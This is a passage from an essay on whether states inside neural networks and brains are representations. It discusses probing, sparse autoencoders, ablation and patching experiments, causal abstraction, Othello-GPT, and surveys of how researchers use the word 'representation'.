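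Many researchers instead identify features with directions in activation space. This definition suits sparse autoencoders, but Sharkey and colleagues note that later work refuted the assumption that every feature is a single direction. The circle in the modular-addition network, for instance, needs two dimensions. Defining features as directions or larger subspaces specifies vehicles but not their content. A label such as "golf" adds a claim about content that the definition doesn't support.

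### Features in random networks

If sparse autoencoders find what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether words had been correctly marked as activating the feature.

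In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word occurred. Training made more difference in the smallest models.

The features of random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. A typical feature from a random network responded to one word, such as "papers" or "trainers". Trained networks also had such features, but in later layers their features increasingly responded to a range of words, and some of these broader features still had accurate labels. One from the 7-billion-weight model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since most words are absent from any one sentence, and that random weights largely preserve this sparsity.

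On Dretske's definition, the "papers" unit indicates the word "papers". But the random network didn't acquire this response through training and doesn't use it for anything. So a feature can have a clear label and not even be a receptor.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained but randomized parts of the autoencoder. In some versions, either the directions or the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could move only a limited distance from those values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of how well single features match known concepts. They also did about as well when researchers used the features to edit the model's answers (0.73 compared with 0.72).

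These numbers need careful interpretation because the version with limited movement still let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of over two thousand dimensions. A test on artificial data is easier to interpret because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues built lists of 100 activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. They tried four kinds of autoencoder, and all four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed most of the rest, which is another form of the bias that Lampinen and colleagues describe.

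### Whether learned encoding is evidence of use

A successful probe or a well-labelled feature shows that a state indicates some property. If researchers can also show that training produced the state because of what it indicates, then the state meets Dretske's conditions for a representation and is a receptor. Decoding can't support a stronger claim than this, and Ramsey's firing pin meets the same conditions. B's second unit isn't even a receptor, because it has no role it could have been recruited for.

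The natural reply is that learned encoding is itself evidence of function. If a network makes a property much easier to read than its untrained copy does, and the probe passes its controls, encoding the property probably helped the network do its task. Otherwise, it would be a coincidence that training made this property easier to read rather than any of countless others.

Braun and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this. They found that resistance to noise in the weights forces a network's geometry to reflect its task, while resistance to noise in the inputs and accuracy on new data do not. In a linear network, suitably scaled noise in the weights does least damage when the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared output weights is as small as possible. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), this sum is 4 in both A and B. The minimum is about 2.83, which a network can reach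 with one hidden unit that computes 0.84(x₁ + x₂) and an output weight of 1.19. That unit takes the same value for both inputs, so no probe could recover x₂ from it. Pressure to resist this kind of noise therefore removes information that the output doesn't need, which makes it more likely that the network uses whatever remains decodable.

The argument depends on how strong such pressure is in practice. Braun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may favour solutions of this kind, for example when it starts from small weights, but they didn't show that it always does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* provides evidence that networks often retain information they don't need. It also points out that a decodable property may be irrelevant to a network's decisions but correlated with some other property in the data. The reply is most convincing for properties that are hard to compute from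 the input, such as grammatical links between words, because a network is unlikely to encode them by accident.

NETtalk is a fairly good case for the reply. Its input code made "a" no more similar to "e" than to "b", so the codes for individual letters don't explain why the hidden layer grouped vowels together. The surrounding letters might explain it, since vowels tend to have consonants as neighbours. An untrained copy of the network would show how much of the clustering came from that. If most of it came from training, the grouping probably helped NETtalk pronounce words. Showing that the network used the grouping would require removing the difference between vowels and consonants from the hidden activations and seeing which sounds went wrong.

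## Intervention experiments: states that the network uses

Removing NETtalk's distinction between vowels and consonants would be an intervention, an experiment that changes an internal state and measures the effect on the output. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a real example in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. After a phrase such as "the keys to the cabinet", a language model should choose "are" over "is", and a probe can often detect from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. In 2022 Karim Lasri and colleagues erased this information from a model's activations, and the model became worse at choosing the verb. Millière and Buckner consider this strong evidence that the model had used the information, which a probe could not have shown.

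### Ablation, patching and steering

A very small model can illustrate the main techniques. Suppose that it chooses between "is" and "are", and that its input x is 1 after a plural noun and −1 after a singular one. A hidden unit n takes the same value as x. The model's preference for "are" is

s = 2n + x

so the input affects the output both through n and directly. The model chooses "are" if s is positive and "is" if s is negative.

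Ablation removes a state's contribution, for example by setting the state to zero:

- After "keys", n = 1 and s = 3, so the model chooses "are".
- If we set n to 0, s falls to 1, and the model still chooses "are".

Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another:

- After "key", n = −1 and s = −3, so the model chooses "is".
- If we copy in n = 1 from the run on "keys", s rises to 1, and the model chooses "are".

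Steering pushes a state in a chosen direction, or holds it at a chosen value:

- After "key", n = −1 and s = −3, so the model chooses "is".
- If we add 3 to n, n becomes 2 and s becomes 3, so the model chooses "are".

The ablation didn't change the model's choice, although n normally contributes most to it. Yetman compares such cases to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Networks often have backups of this kind, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a state has no effect. But an experimenter can test for backups by rerunning the network on the same input, removing each cause separately and then both together.

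Steering raises the opposite worry, because it can produce states that never occur normally, such as a value of 2 in our unit. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded most strongly to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* concludes that the feature is a causal lever which the system actively exploits. The experiment shows that the feature can control the output, but not whether it has a similar role in an ordinary conversation. Ablating the feature at its ordinary values would be better evidence of that.

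### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given state. Let Y(x, n) be the model's preference for "are" given an input x and a value n of the hidden unit, and let n(x) be the value that the unit normally takes for that input. If x₀ is "key" and x₁ is "keys", then

total effect = Y(x₁, n(x₁)) − Y(x₀, n(x₀)) = 3 − (−3) = 6

indirect effect = Y(x₀, n(x₁)) − Y(x₀, n(x₀)) = 1 − (−3) = 4

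direct effect = Y(x₁, n(x₀)) − Y(x₀, n(x₀)) = −1 − (−3) = 2

The indirect effect is the result of our patching experiment. To find the direct effect, we change the input but hold the unit at its old value. Here the two effects add up to the total effect because the model adds the contributions of the two routes. In a model that produced "are" only if both routes signalled a plural, changing one route at a time would do nothing, so both effects would be zero even though the total effect was not.

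Jesse Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models in 2020 to find which parts linked professions with "he" or "she". Aaron Mueller and co-authors (2024) used the same idea to describe interpretability as a whole. On their account, researchers are searching for mediators, and their methods differ in the kind of mediator they consider (such as single units, attention heads or directions in activation space) and in how they search for it.

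Finding that a state is a causal mediator is compatible with either view. Ramsey called receptors causal mediators, but his objection was to treating *mere* mediators as representations. A symbol stored by a classical program also mediates between the program's input and its output, and he accepts that it can be a representation. We do have to concede to him that the experiments can be described without the word "representation". The indirect effect of n is 4 whether or not n stands for anything, so anyone who says it stands for a plural subject has to add a further condition.

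### Patching illusions

Before adding conditions, we need to know that the intervention has found a state the network uses, and patching can mislead about this. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda gave a simple example. A network receives a number x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first unit carries x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third actually affects it.

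Suppose a researcher patches the direction in which the first two units rise together. An input of 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3), so the sum of the first two units is 1 in one run and 3 in the other. To make the first run match the second along this direction, the patch raises both units by 1, which gives (2, 1, 1). The output is now 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as it would be if the network stored x in that direction. But the patch has used information from the first unit, which does not affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

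Ablation would give the same wrong answer, because removing the direction changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and reduces the output to zero. We can expose the illusion by patching the first two units completely, which gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. If the direction carried the network's record of x, patching both units that make it up should have worked at least as well as patching the direction alone.

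Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in language models, including in the recall of facts, where they thought it helped explain why editing weights can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it covered some good explanations, and that the reported cases came from how the experimenters had trained and tested their patches. The dispute is partly about how common the problem is, and the small network shows only that it is possible. In late 2025 Satchel Grant and colleagues found that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. They distinguished harmless shifts, which don't affect later layers, from ones that activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and proposed a way to keep patched states closer to natural ones.

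### Harding's three conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network at some layer, so that the earlier layers produce a pattern of activations and the later ones read it. She proposes that the pattern represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to do its task.
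- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

A successful probe is enough for the first condition. The second requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain, hardly affects probes for other properties, and worsens the network's output in an expected way. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about grammatical number makes each 50% likely, the model was using that information, but if the model switches to "was", the intervention has damaged something else.

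To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter corrects the state instead of removing information. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, BERT should rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical. If it does, the original state misrepresented the word.

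Few experiments fully meet these standards. The erasure method used in the study of "is" and "are" removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a more complex probe may still detect the property. Erasure can also remove information about other properties that share the same directions. Researchers can check for general damage by erasing the same number of random directions and comparing the results.

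Patching avoids some of this because "key" and "keys" differ in little except number, but few properties have such closely matched pairs. When we patch, we also assume that the state we copy is correct. If the model had processed "keys" as singular, copying that state would show the effect of another run's state, but to identify misrepresentation we need to know what would have happened if the state had been correct.

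A gun's firing pin meets all three of Harding's conditions. It meets the first because it indicates the trigger's position. Jamming the pin makes the gun worse in the expected way, since it no longer fires when someone pulls the trigger. If a knock drives the pin forward, correcting this by holding the pin back improves the output, because it prevents an unwanted shot. The pin meets even the condition about misrepresentation, which sounds the most demanding, because anything with a job can do it wrongly. Harding has a partial defence, since she offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim they are sufficient.

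*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the misrepresentation condition redundant for its purposes. Its accuracy and use conditions correspond to Harding's first two, and it adds coherence and uniformity. Coherence requires states for logically related claims to fit together. This would exclude the pin, which has no other states to cohere with, but it would exclude an edge detector for the same reason. Coherence is a condition on beliefs, and many representations are not beliefs.

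### Robust behaviour and reasoning

Yetman drops the condition about misrepresentation because an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one to failure. A map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else is good enough for a driver who stays on the highways, while someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably go astray. Yetman also objects to the way Harding ties representation to a single task, because a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any part of the city to any other. His own conditions therefore refer to robust behaviour towards whatever the state represents.

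The pin seems to meet these conditions too, including the one about robustness, since the gun also fires when someone pulls the trigger in the dark or in the rain. This is a more serious problem for Yetman than for Harding because Yetman claims his four conditions are jointly sufficient. He could answer that the gun isn't robust enough, but he admits standards of robustness vary with the task and the environment. A better answer would draw on his example of the map and require that the same state serve several tasks. The pin would fail that requirement because it has only one use.

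In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from different theories of representation. A state must carry information, affect behaviour, take part in patterns of reasoning familiar from everyday psychology, match the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection. The firing pin is clearly excluded only by the condition about reasoning. It clearly carries information and affects behaviour, its two positions match two positions of the trigger, and it results from selection if a gunsmith's choice counts.

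Some of the evidence Goldstein and Levinstein give for that condition comes from decoding. For example, Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The arrangement of the activations matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states, even where the pattern was fractal. The match is impressive, but it doesn't by itself show that later layers use the arrangement. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that sparse autoencoders partly answer the worry about unused information, because they extract features without a list of properties to look for. They say the same of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This seems wrong, because such methods can still find patterns that the network never uses.

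The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which a state combines with others. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active on the way to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate state combined with the request for a capital, much as a premise combines with a question. The Texas features lead to "Austin" when someone asks for a capital and would lead to other answers given other questions, whereas a relay such as a firing pin always leads to the same result. Ramsey might still describe them as a more elaborate switch, but he could no longer base his case on the comparison with the pin.

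### Relations that the network exploits

Researchers have found that activations for colour words mirror the similarities between colours, but structural matches like this are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match can support representation only if the system exploits it. This requires that the network's processing be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and that its success depend on how well those relations match the relations among the things it represents.

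Williams borrows an example from Nicholas Shea to explain the first part. Suppose that neurons differ in colour and the differences happen to mirror some relation in the world. No brain process responds to neurons' colour, so the match explains nothing. The second part rules out coincidences. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might affect its behaviour and also match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match doesn't help explain the frog's success at catching flies.

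An experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) bears on the first part. They studied how language models name capital cities and found a step at which a model added a list of numbers to its activations, changing the answer they favoured from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list to the activations for China, the favoured answer became "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that the model may work out the difference between its states for France and Paris and apply it to Poland. If so, the relation between two states would itself affect the answer.

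The first part of Williams's proposal, sensitivity to relations, excludes the firing pin. The cartridge goes off when the pin strikes it, and no part of the gun compares one position of the pin with another. The second part alone wouldn't exclude the pin, since Facchin had already shown that it passes a test of that kind. The first part also excludes the unit n in our small model. Williams can accept this result, since he allows that some representations may depend on information instead of structure.

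Williams proposes testing which match matters by strengthening one while leaving its rivals unchanged. A model's states for countries and cities might match the real relation between countries and their capitals, or only how often the names occur together. These patterns differ for Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. An experimenter could adjust the activations towards one pattern and then the other, and compare the effects on performance.

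In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues identified directions in a model's activations that seemed to encode the latitude and longitude of cities. When they moved a city's activations along these directions, away from its true position, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving them towards the true position helped only slightly, perhaps because the model was already doing about as well as it could. Williams points out that the study tested no rival match. A pattern based on which names occur together might have produced an even larger effect.

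### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction extends these tests from single states to whole algorithms. A researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate steps and proposes which part of the network corresponds to each step. She then patches each part and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

Suppose a network is given two pairs of shapes and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm first computes whether the first pair matches (p) and whether the second pair matches (q), then answers "yes" if p and q are the same. If the first pair is two circles and the second is a square and a triangle, p is true and q is false, so the answer is "no". If we replace p with its value from an input whose first pair doesn't match, p and q are both false and the answer becomes "yes". We then replace the network activations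 that are supposed to represent p with those from the same input, and check whether the network also answers "yes". The share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer measures how well the algorithm fits.

A value such as p may be spread over many units, so researchers use a map that redescribes the activations in new coordinates, patch one of those coordinates, and translate the result back into activations. Denis Sutter and co-authors (2025) proved that if this map can be as complicated as we like, we can map almost any algorithm onto almost any network, given assumptions they considered reasonable.

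One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations therefore identify the input, and a complicated map can use them to compute the result of every step of the algorithm. When we change the result of a step, the map can also supply activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the answer.

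Sutter and co-authors also tested language models with random weights on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Untrained models can't do this task, but with sufficiently complex maps they matched an algorithm for it perfectly. The result resembles the old problem that we can pair a rock's temperatures with the steps of a computation, except that here the pairing also holds under interventions.

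The natural reply is to restrict the maps, for instance to linear ones. Sutter and co-authors accept that some restriction is necessary, but they argue that linear maps alone may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. If we allow more complex maps, they see no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be.

Harding asks for probes that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, and tentatively requires them to be linear and as small as possible. The units of the next layer start by taking weighted sums, so a linear map extracts something that the network could extract in one step. This reason to prefer linear maps is based on the network's structure rather than the experimenter's convenience. It doesn't rule out nonlinear maps, because several later layers together can compute much more than a weighted sum. A claim that a network implements an algorithm should therefore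 specify which maps the researcher allowed.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Even a well-restricted map may allow more than one description of a state's content. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello without receiving a picture of the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and found that only nonlinear probes succeeded. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board when it was trained to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. Both groups changed the state for a square and found that the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

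So the same network seemed to represent "black" in one study and "mine" in the other. The interventions couldn't distinguish between these descriptions because each determines the other once we know whose turn it is. If black is about to move, a black piece is "mine", so an intervention that changes the piece's color also changes whose piece it is.

We could test whether the state means "black" or "mine" by patching between turns. We would copy the state for a black piece when black is about to move into a run in which white is about to move. The model should then continue as if the square held a black piece if the state means "black", or a white piece if it means "mine". The second result is more likely, because the linear probe's success suggests that the same direction means "mine" for both players.

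Such a result would rule out "black" but would still leave more than one possible content. The list of moves always determines the board, so "this piece is mine" is true exactly when the list belongs to a certain, very large set. A sceptic could say that the state represents only that the list belongs to this set. The two descriptions agree in every legal game. Most researchers would prefer the first because it is far simpler, but Egan could reply that simplicity for us is a practical reason for choosing a gloss.

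### Success at which task?

Interventions can rule out many proposed contents. If erasing a state makes a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" but doesn't affect its choice of tense, the state is a poor candidate for representing tense. But every test described here relies on a standard for which outputs are better. Harding gets this standard by stipulating the task. Williams thinks we can do better, and he uses an imaginary case to show why that matters.

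Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. Without retraining, a language model still answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, and the state behind it may misrepresent Poland, but the answer is still correct if the task is to predict what people are likely to write. The activations and the results of every intervention are the same in either case.

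Williams decides the matter by looking at how training shaped the model. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and predicting a likely falsehood counts as a success. Many models then go through a second stage in which people rate their answers, often for honesty and helpfulness. Williams argues that this stage favours true answers because they are true, which makes truth part of the model's task. He thinks that even a model without the second stage could represent facts about the world, if it used them to predict text.

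It is less clear that human ratings favour truth itself. Raters who haven't heard about Kraków will prefer "Warsaw", so their ratings directly reward answers that they believe. Williams can reply that raters' beliefs about capitals are mostly true, and that this is why the training works. Similarly, evolution rewarded the frog's snapping at small dark things because most of them were flies. To separate truth from what raters believe, a researcher would have to train models on questions where the raters were often mistaken and see whether the models gave the true answers or the ones the raters believed. Patching activations in an existing model can't replace that experiment, because the disagreement is about why training favoured the state, and two models with different training histories could have exactly the same weights.

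## Surveys and analyses of how researchers use the word "representation"

Ramsey's argument against receptors includes the claim that scientists call a cell or a hidden unit a representation because it responds reliably to something, without giving any further reason. Philosophers have mostly supported such claims with quotations and case studies. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery instead asked researchers to describe examples of brain activity.

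### A survey about faces and houses

For *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) advertised a survey online and sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked. The survey was completed by 736 people. They analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who were at least graduate students. They chose not to recruit computer scientists, so their results provide little direct evidence about machine learning.

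Each participant read four versions of an invented experiment on the fusiform face area, a region of the brain that responds strongly to faces. They then rated six descriptions of the brain's response from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): it responds to the faces, processes them, carries information about them, represents them, is about them, and identifies them.

| Study | What participants read | Result |
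|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recording came from one neuron, or from the whole area | Made little difference |
| 2 | The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces; there was no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| 3 | The area's activity correlated with faces, or the area also belonged to a larger network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
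| 4 | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject "misrepresents" |

In the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the brain responded to the faces, processed them and carried information about them. When asked whether it "represents" the faces, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Yet a large majority answered yes when asked whether cognition involves representations.

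Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is unclear, because researchers don't know what a brain state needs in order to count as a representation. They also called the concept confused, because participants who refuse to speak of error seem to treat representations as natural signs. Unlike a representation, a natural sign can't be wrong about what it indicates, as with smoke and fire.

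The case that the concept is unclear is stronger than the case that it is confused. The choice of description accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers in the first three studies, but only about 2% in the fourth, so participants seem to have been reluctant to attribute any kind of mistake to the brain, not just misrepresentation. They may have wanted more evidence than one odd response to a house. In a discussion below Favela and Machery (2024), *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, Machery accepted that the data could not exclude this, though he thought the area's well-known role in recognising faces counted against it. But someone who is unsure whether the area represents faces has no reason to say that it misrepresented a house.

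The third study also tested only one kind of function, a part's contribution to a larger system. Dretske cares about another kind, what learning or evolution selected the part to do. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery agree that participants might answer differently if the description mentioned evolution.

The results cast doubt on Ramsey's premise about scientists. Participants who read that an area responded only to faces were considering a textbook example of a receptor, yet on average they did not commit to calling it a representation. Ramsey could answer that his premise concerns the theories scientists publish. Machery noted that researchers readily attribute face representations to this area in published work, and wondered why his participants were so reluctant to do the same. If both observations are right, researchers often write "represents" where they would hesitate to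 use the word if asked directly.

The majority who said that cognition involves representations may not agree with one another. Inman Harvey, whose target-following robot Facchin discussed, pointed out that some scientists use representations to explain cognition, while others think a theory of cognition has to explain representations. Both groups would say that cognition involves representations. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Ben Baker objected to the label "mainstream representationalism" for a similar reason. He thought it was an odd name for the wide use of a word whose theoretical commitments are uncertain.

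In an earlier survey, published in 2017, Oscar Vilarroya directly asked researchers who had published on place cells, and on decoding patterns in brain scans, how they understood neural representation. He used their replies to list the properties that a neural representation should have. Asking people for a definition lets them reflect more carefully, but they may describe a use that they don't follow in practice. Favela and Machery avoided that problem by having participants apply the word, but they didn't learn the participants' reasons.

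### Reform, replace or leave alone

Favela and Machery have become more tolerant of the word. They titled a 2022 preprint of the study *The Untenable Status Quo*. The published version was neutral between reforming the concept and eliminating it, though they expected most researchers to prefer reform. By 2024 they doubted that either would work, because scientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and eliminating the word would require an alternative that whole fields would accept. They therefore added a third option, living with the imprecision, as biologists have done with "gene".

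The podcast Brain Inspired summarises Favela and Machery's follow-up as arguing that slightly different uses of "representation" may be acceptable and may even help people in different fields communicate. The neuroscientist John Krakauer replied in a commentary called *Where did real representations go?* He reads Favela and Machery as saying that imprecision should be encouraged because the term probably refers to nothing real, which he considers a sad fate for such a deep concept. The survey can't show that the term refers to nothing real, because participants could be unsure how to apply the word to a brain state even if that state does exactly what a map does.

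Other critics deny that the concept needs repair. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, see the ambiguity as a sign of science in progress. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, argues that concepts can help scientists without sorting things into categories. For example, researchers have studied disinformation as a virus, using models borrowed from epidemiology. A survey asking them whether a false rumour really is a virus would miss how the concept helps them. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) extends this criticism to Ramsey, whose job description is also an attempt to say what counts as a representation.

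The comparison is effective against the argument that "representation" should be eliminated because its boundaries are unclear, but it is less effective against Ramsey. People who model disinformation as a virus know that rumours have no RNA. If "representation" were borrowed in the same way, scientists would have to be equally careful not to assume that a brain state has content, or that an animal's mistake must come from a state with false content. Many scientists do assume such things, and Ramsey asks what justifies these assumptions.

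Favela and Machery think that imprecision about what "representation" means prolongs some disputes, including one about concepts. Brain areas that control movement sometimes become active when people retrieve and use concepts. Some neuroscientists take this activity to be part of the conceptual representation, while critics consider it incidental. A clearer definition would help, but researchers could also make progress by disrupting the motor areas and testing whether people then understand the concepts less well.

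### Correlation, use and purpose

Conceptual analyses try to explain why researchers describe the same brain state so differently. In 2022 Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording distinguished three aspects of representation in neuroscience: a state correlates with what it represents, it has a characteristic effect on behaviour, and the behaviour serves some purpose. Favela and Machery's second study varied the correlation and their third suggested a causal role, but none of their studies varied the purpose.

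Baker and colleagues later extended the comparison to philosophy and computer science. They describe an intermediate category, states whose information is useful or in a usable format, between states that merely carry information and states that the system uses. Information can be useful without being in a usable format, or the reverse. Signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but they need much more processing before that information is easy to read. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a very readable form, even though texture doesn't help the rat get through the maze.

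The distinctions also clarify the survey's question about error. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose an outlet produces the same response in the face area as a face does. If "represents" means only "carries information about", the response represents "face or outlet" and contains no error. If we assume that the area's task is to identify other people, the response misrepresents the outlet. And if we want to explain why someone greeted an outlet, we look for the state that caused the greeting. A neuroscientist who uses the word in the first sense is right to reject "misrepresents". However, most of Favela and Machery's participants can't have used it that way, because they agreed less readily that the activity represented faces than that it carried information about them.

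Baker and colleagues don't rank these senses, because each is useful for some research. For instance, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't yet use it to understand anybody. A strict requirement of present use would exclude the phrase, but a psychologist studying language learning would want to count it as a representation. Baker and colleagues conclude that which sense is the real one matters much less in neuroscience.

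Ramsey would suspect that the weakest sense is another definition that makes representations exist by stipulation. But a researcher who says openly that she means only statistical dependence makes no claim he needs to reject. His criticism would apply if she then explained an animal's errors by what the state represents, because a correlation gives no account of error.

### Vectors in machine learning

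In machine learning, "representation" often means only the vector of activations at a layer. An engineer who says that a classifier produces a 512-dimensional representation of each photograph could say "a list of 512 numbers" instead without changing the meaning. In this sense, an untrained network produces representations too, and so does a layer that has no effect on the output.

Researchers can still judge some of these vectors to be better than others. According to the information bottleneck principle, for example, the best representation keeps all the information in the input that matters for the task and discards the rest. The job-description challenge doesn't apply to this claim, which is about statistical dependence, because nobody has said that the vector stands for anything. It would apply if someone said that the vector represents the animal in the photograph as a dog, or that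 the network gave a wrong answer because it misrepresented the animal.

Landau and Keren describe a case where researchers moved from one usage to the other. Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that as models become larger and more capable, their activations become more alike, even between text models and image models. In 2024 they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the hypothesis that the models are converging because they all approximate a single underlying reality.

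Their measure compares similarities between inputs. Suppose that two models produce these vectors:

| | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Model 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) |

Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives dog and wolf a similarity of 0.8 in both models, dog and car 0, and wolf and car 0.6. The models are therefore perfectly aligned, although no input has the same vector in both. But the scores would be the same whether the models had learned about animals or only that photographs of dogs and wolves tend to have grass in the background. Landau and Keren accept "representation" as a name for the vectors, but object that alignment can't establish what the vectors represent.

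Some of the alignment may also be an artefact. Landau and Keren report that when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the greater number of chance correlations in larger models, many of the effects disappeared, though more modest, local forms of alignment remained. The disjunction problem would remain even if all of the alignment had survived this correction.

Scientists also call an entire trained network a representation. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes this use of the word from its use for activation patterns. A whole model represents its target the way a set of equations can represent the flow of a river, because quantities in the model correspond to quantities in the world. When AI researchers call an activation pattern a representation, they usually mean that it does something within the network. Duede prefers to call what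 the layers do "learned transformations", because that term doesn't suggest a correspondence with the world.

Duede's example is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, a measure of the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. The researchers assigned the inputs to stand for elements, but nobody assigned a meaning to the hidden layers. In 2018 the network's developers reported that its first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They took this to show that networks can learn "essential domain knowledge". Duede replies that they had assumed from the start that the layers represented chemistry. The grouping does show which elements produce similar activations, but not that the predictions depend on the grouping, let alone that the hidden layers describe how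 compounds form.

Duede argues that even if the inputs represent elements and each layer represents the one before, it does not follow that every layer represents elements. Duede's example is a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which represents the painting, not the orchard, even if it preserves most of the information about the trees.

He concludes that trained networks represent their targets only as highly idealised models do, with few parts that we can match to parts of the world. One of his reasons is that when a network spreads its processing over all its units, changing any weight changes how it handles everything. Editing experiments have weakened this reason, since some changes to a model's weights alter one fact and leave most others unchanged. But his distinction doesn't depend on it, because a network can predict enthalpies very well, and so be a good model of materials,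 without any hidden state that represents a chemical bond.

### What usage can show

How clearly or consistently researchers use the word "representation" doesn't settle whether brains or networks have representations. Biologists have used "gene" in several ways without casting doubt on heredity, and physicists once agreed on what they meant by "caloric", a fluid that doesn't exist.

Studies of usage are better suited to finding out whether scientists draw conclusions from the word that their data don't support. Baker and colleagues note that when neuroscientists find a correlation and call the activity a representation, readers often take this to imply that later parts of the brain use the information. They also informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, asking how they thought about representation and how they used the term in print. Some thought of it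 in terms of causal effects but published work that dealt only with usable information. Nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small and the visitors had just heard the distinction explained, so the poll is weak evidence about the field. It does suggest that authors could make the mistake by thinking of causal effects when they have evidence only of usable information.

An experiment could test this. *Experimental philosophy of science* recommends following the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who described the same simple system to some people in terms of its functions and to others in terms of its mechanism. The two groups assigned causal responsibility within it differently. One could give two groups of interpretability researchers the same probe results, telling one that a layer "represents" grammatical number and the other that its activations "vary with" it. Both groups would then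 predict what happens when someone erases that information. If the first group more often expected the model's grammar to suffer, the word would have led them to infer that the model uses the information, which a probe's accuracy can't establish.

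## Interpretability findings restated without representational terms

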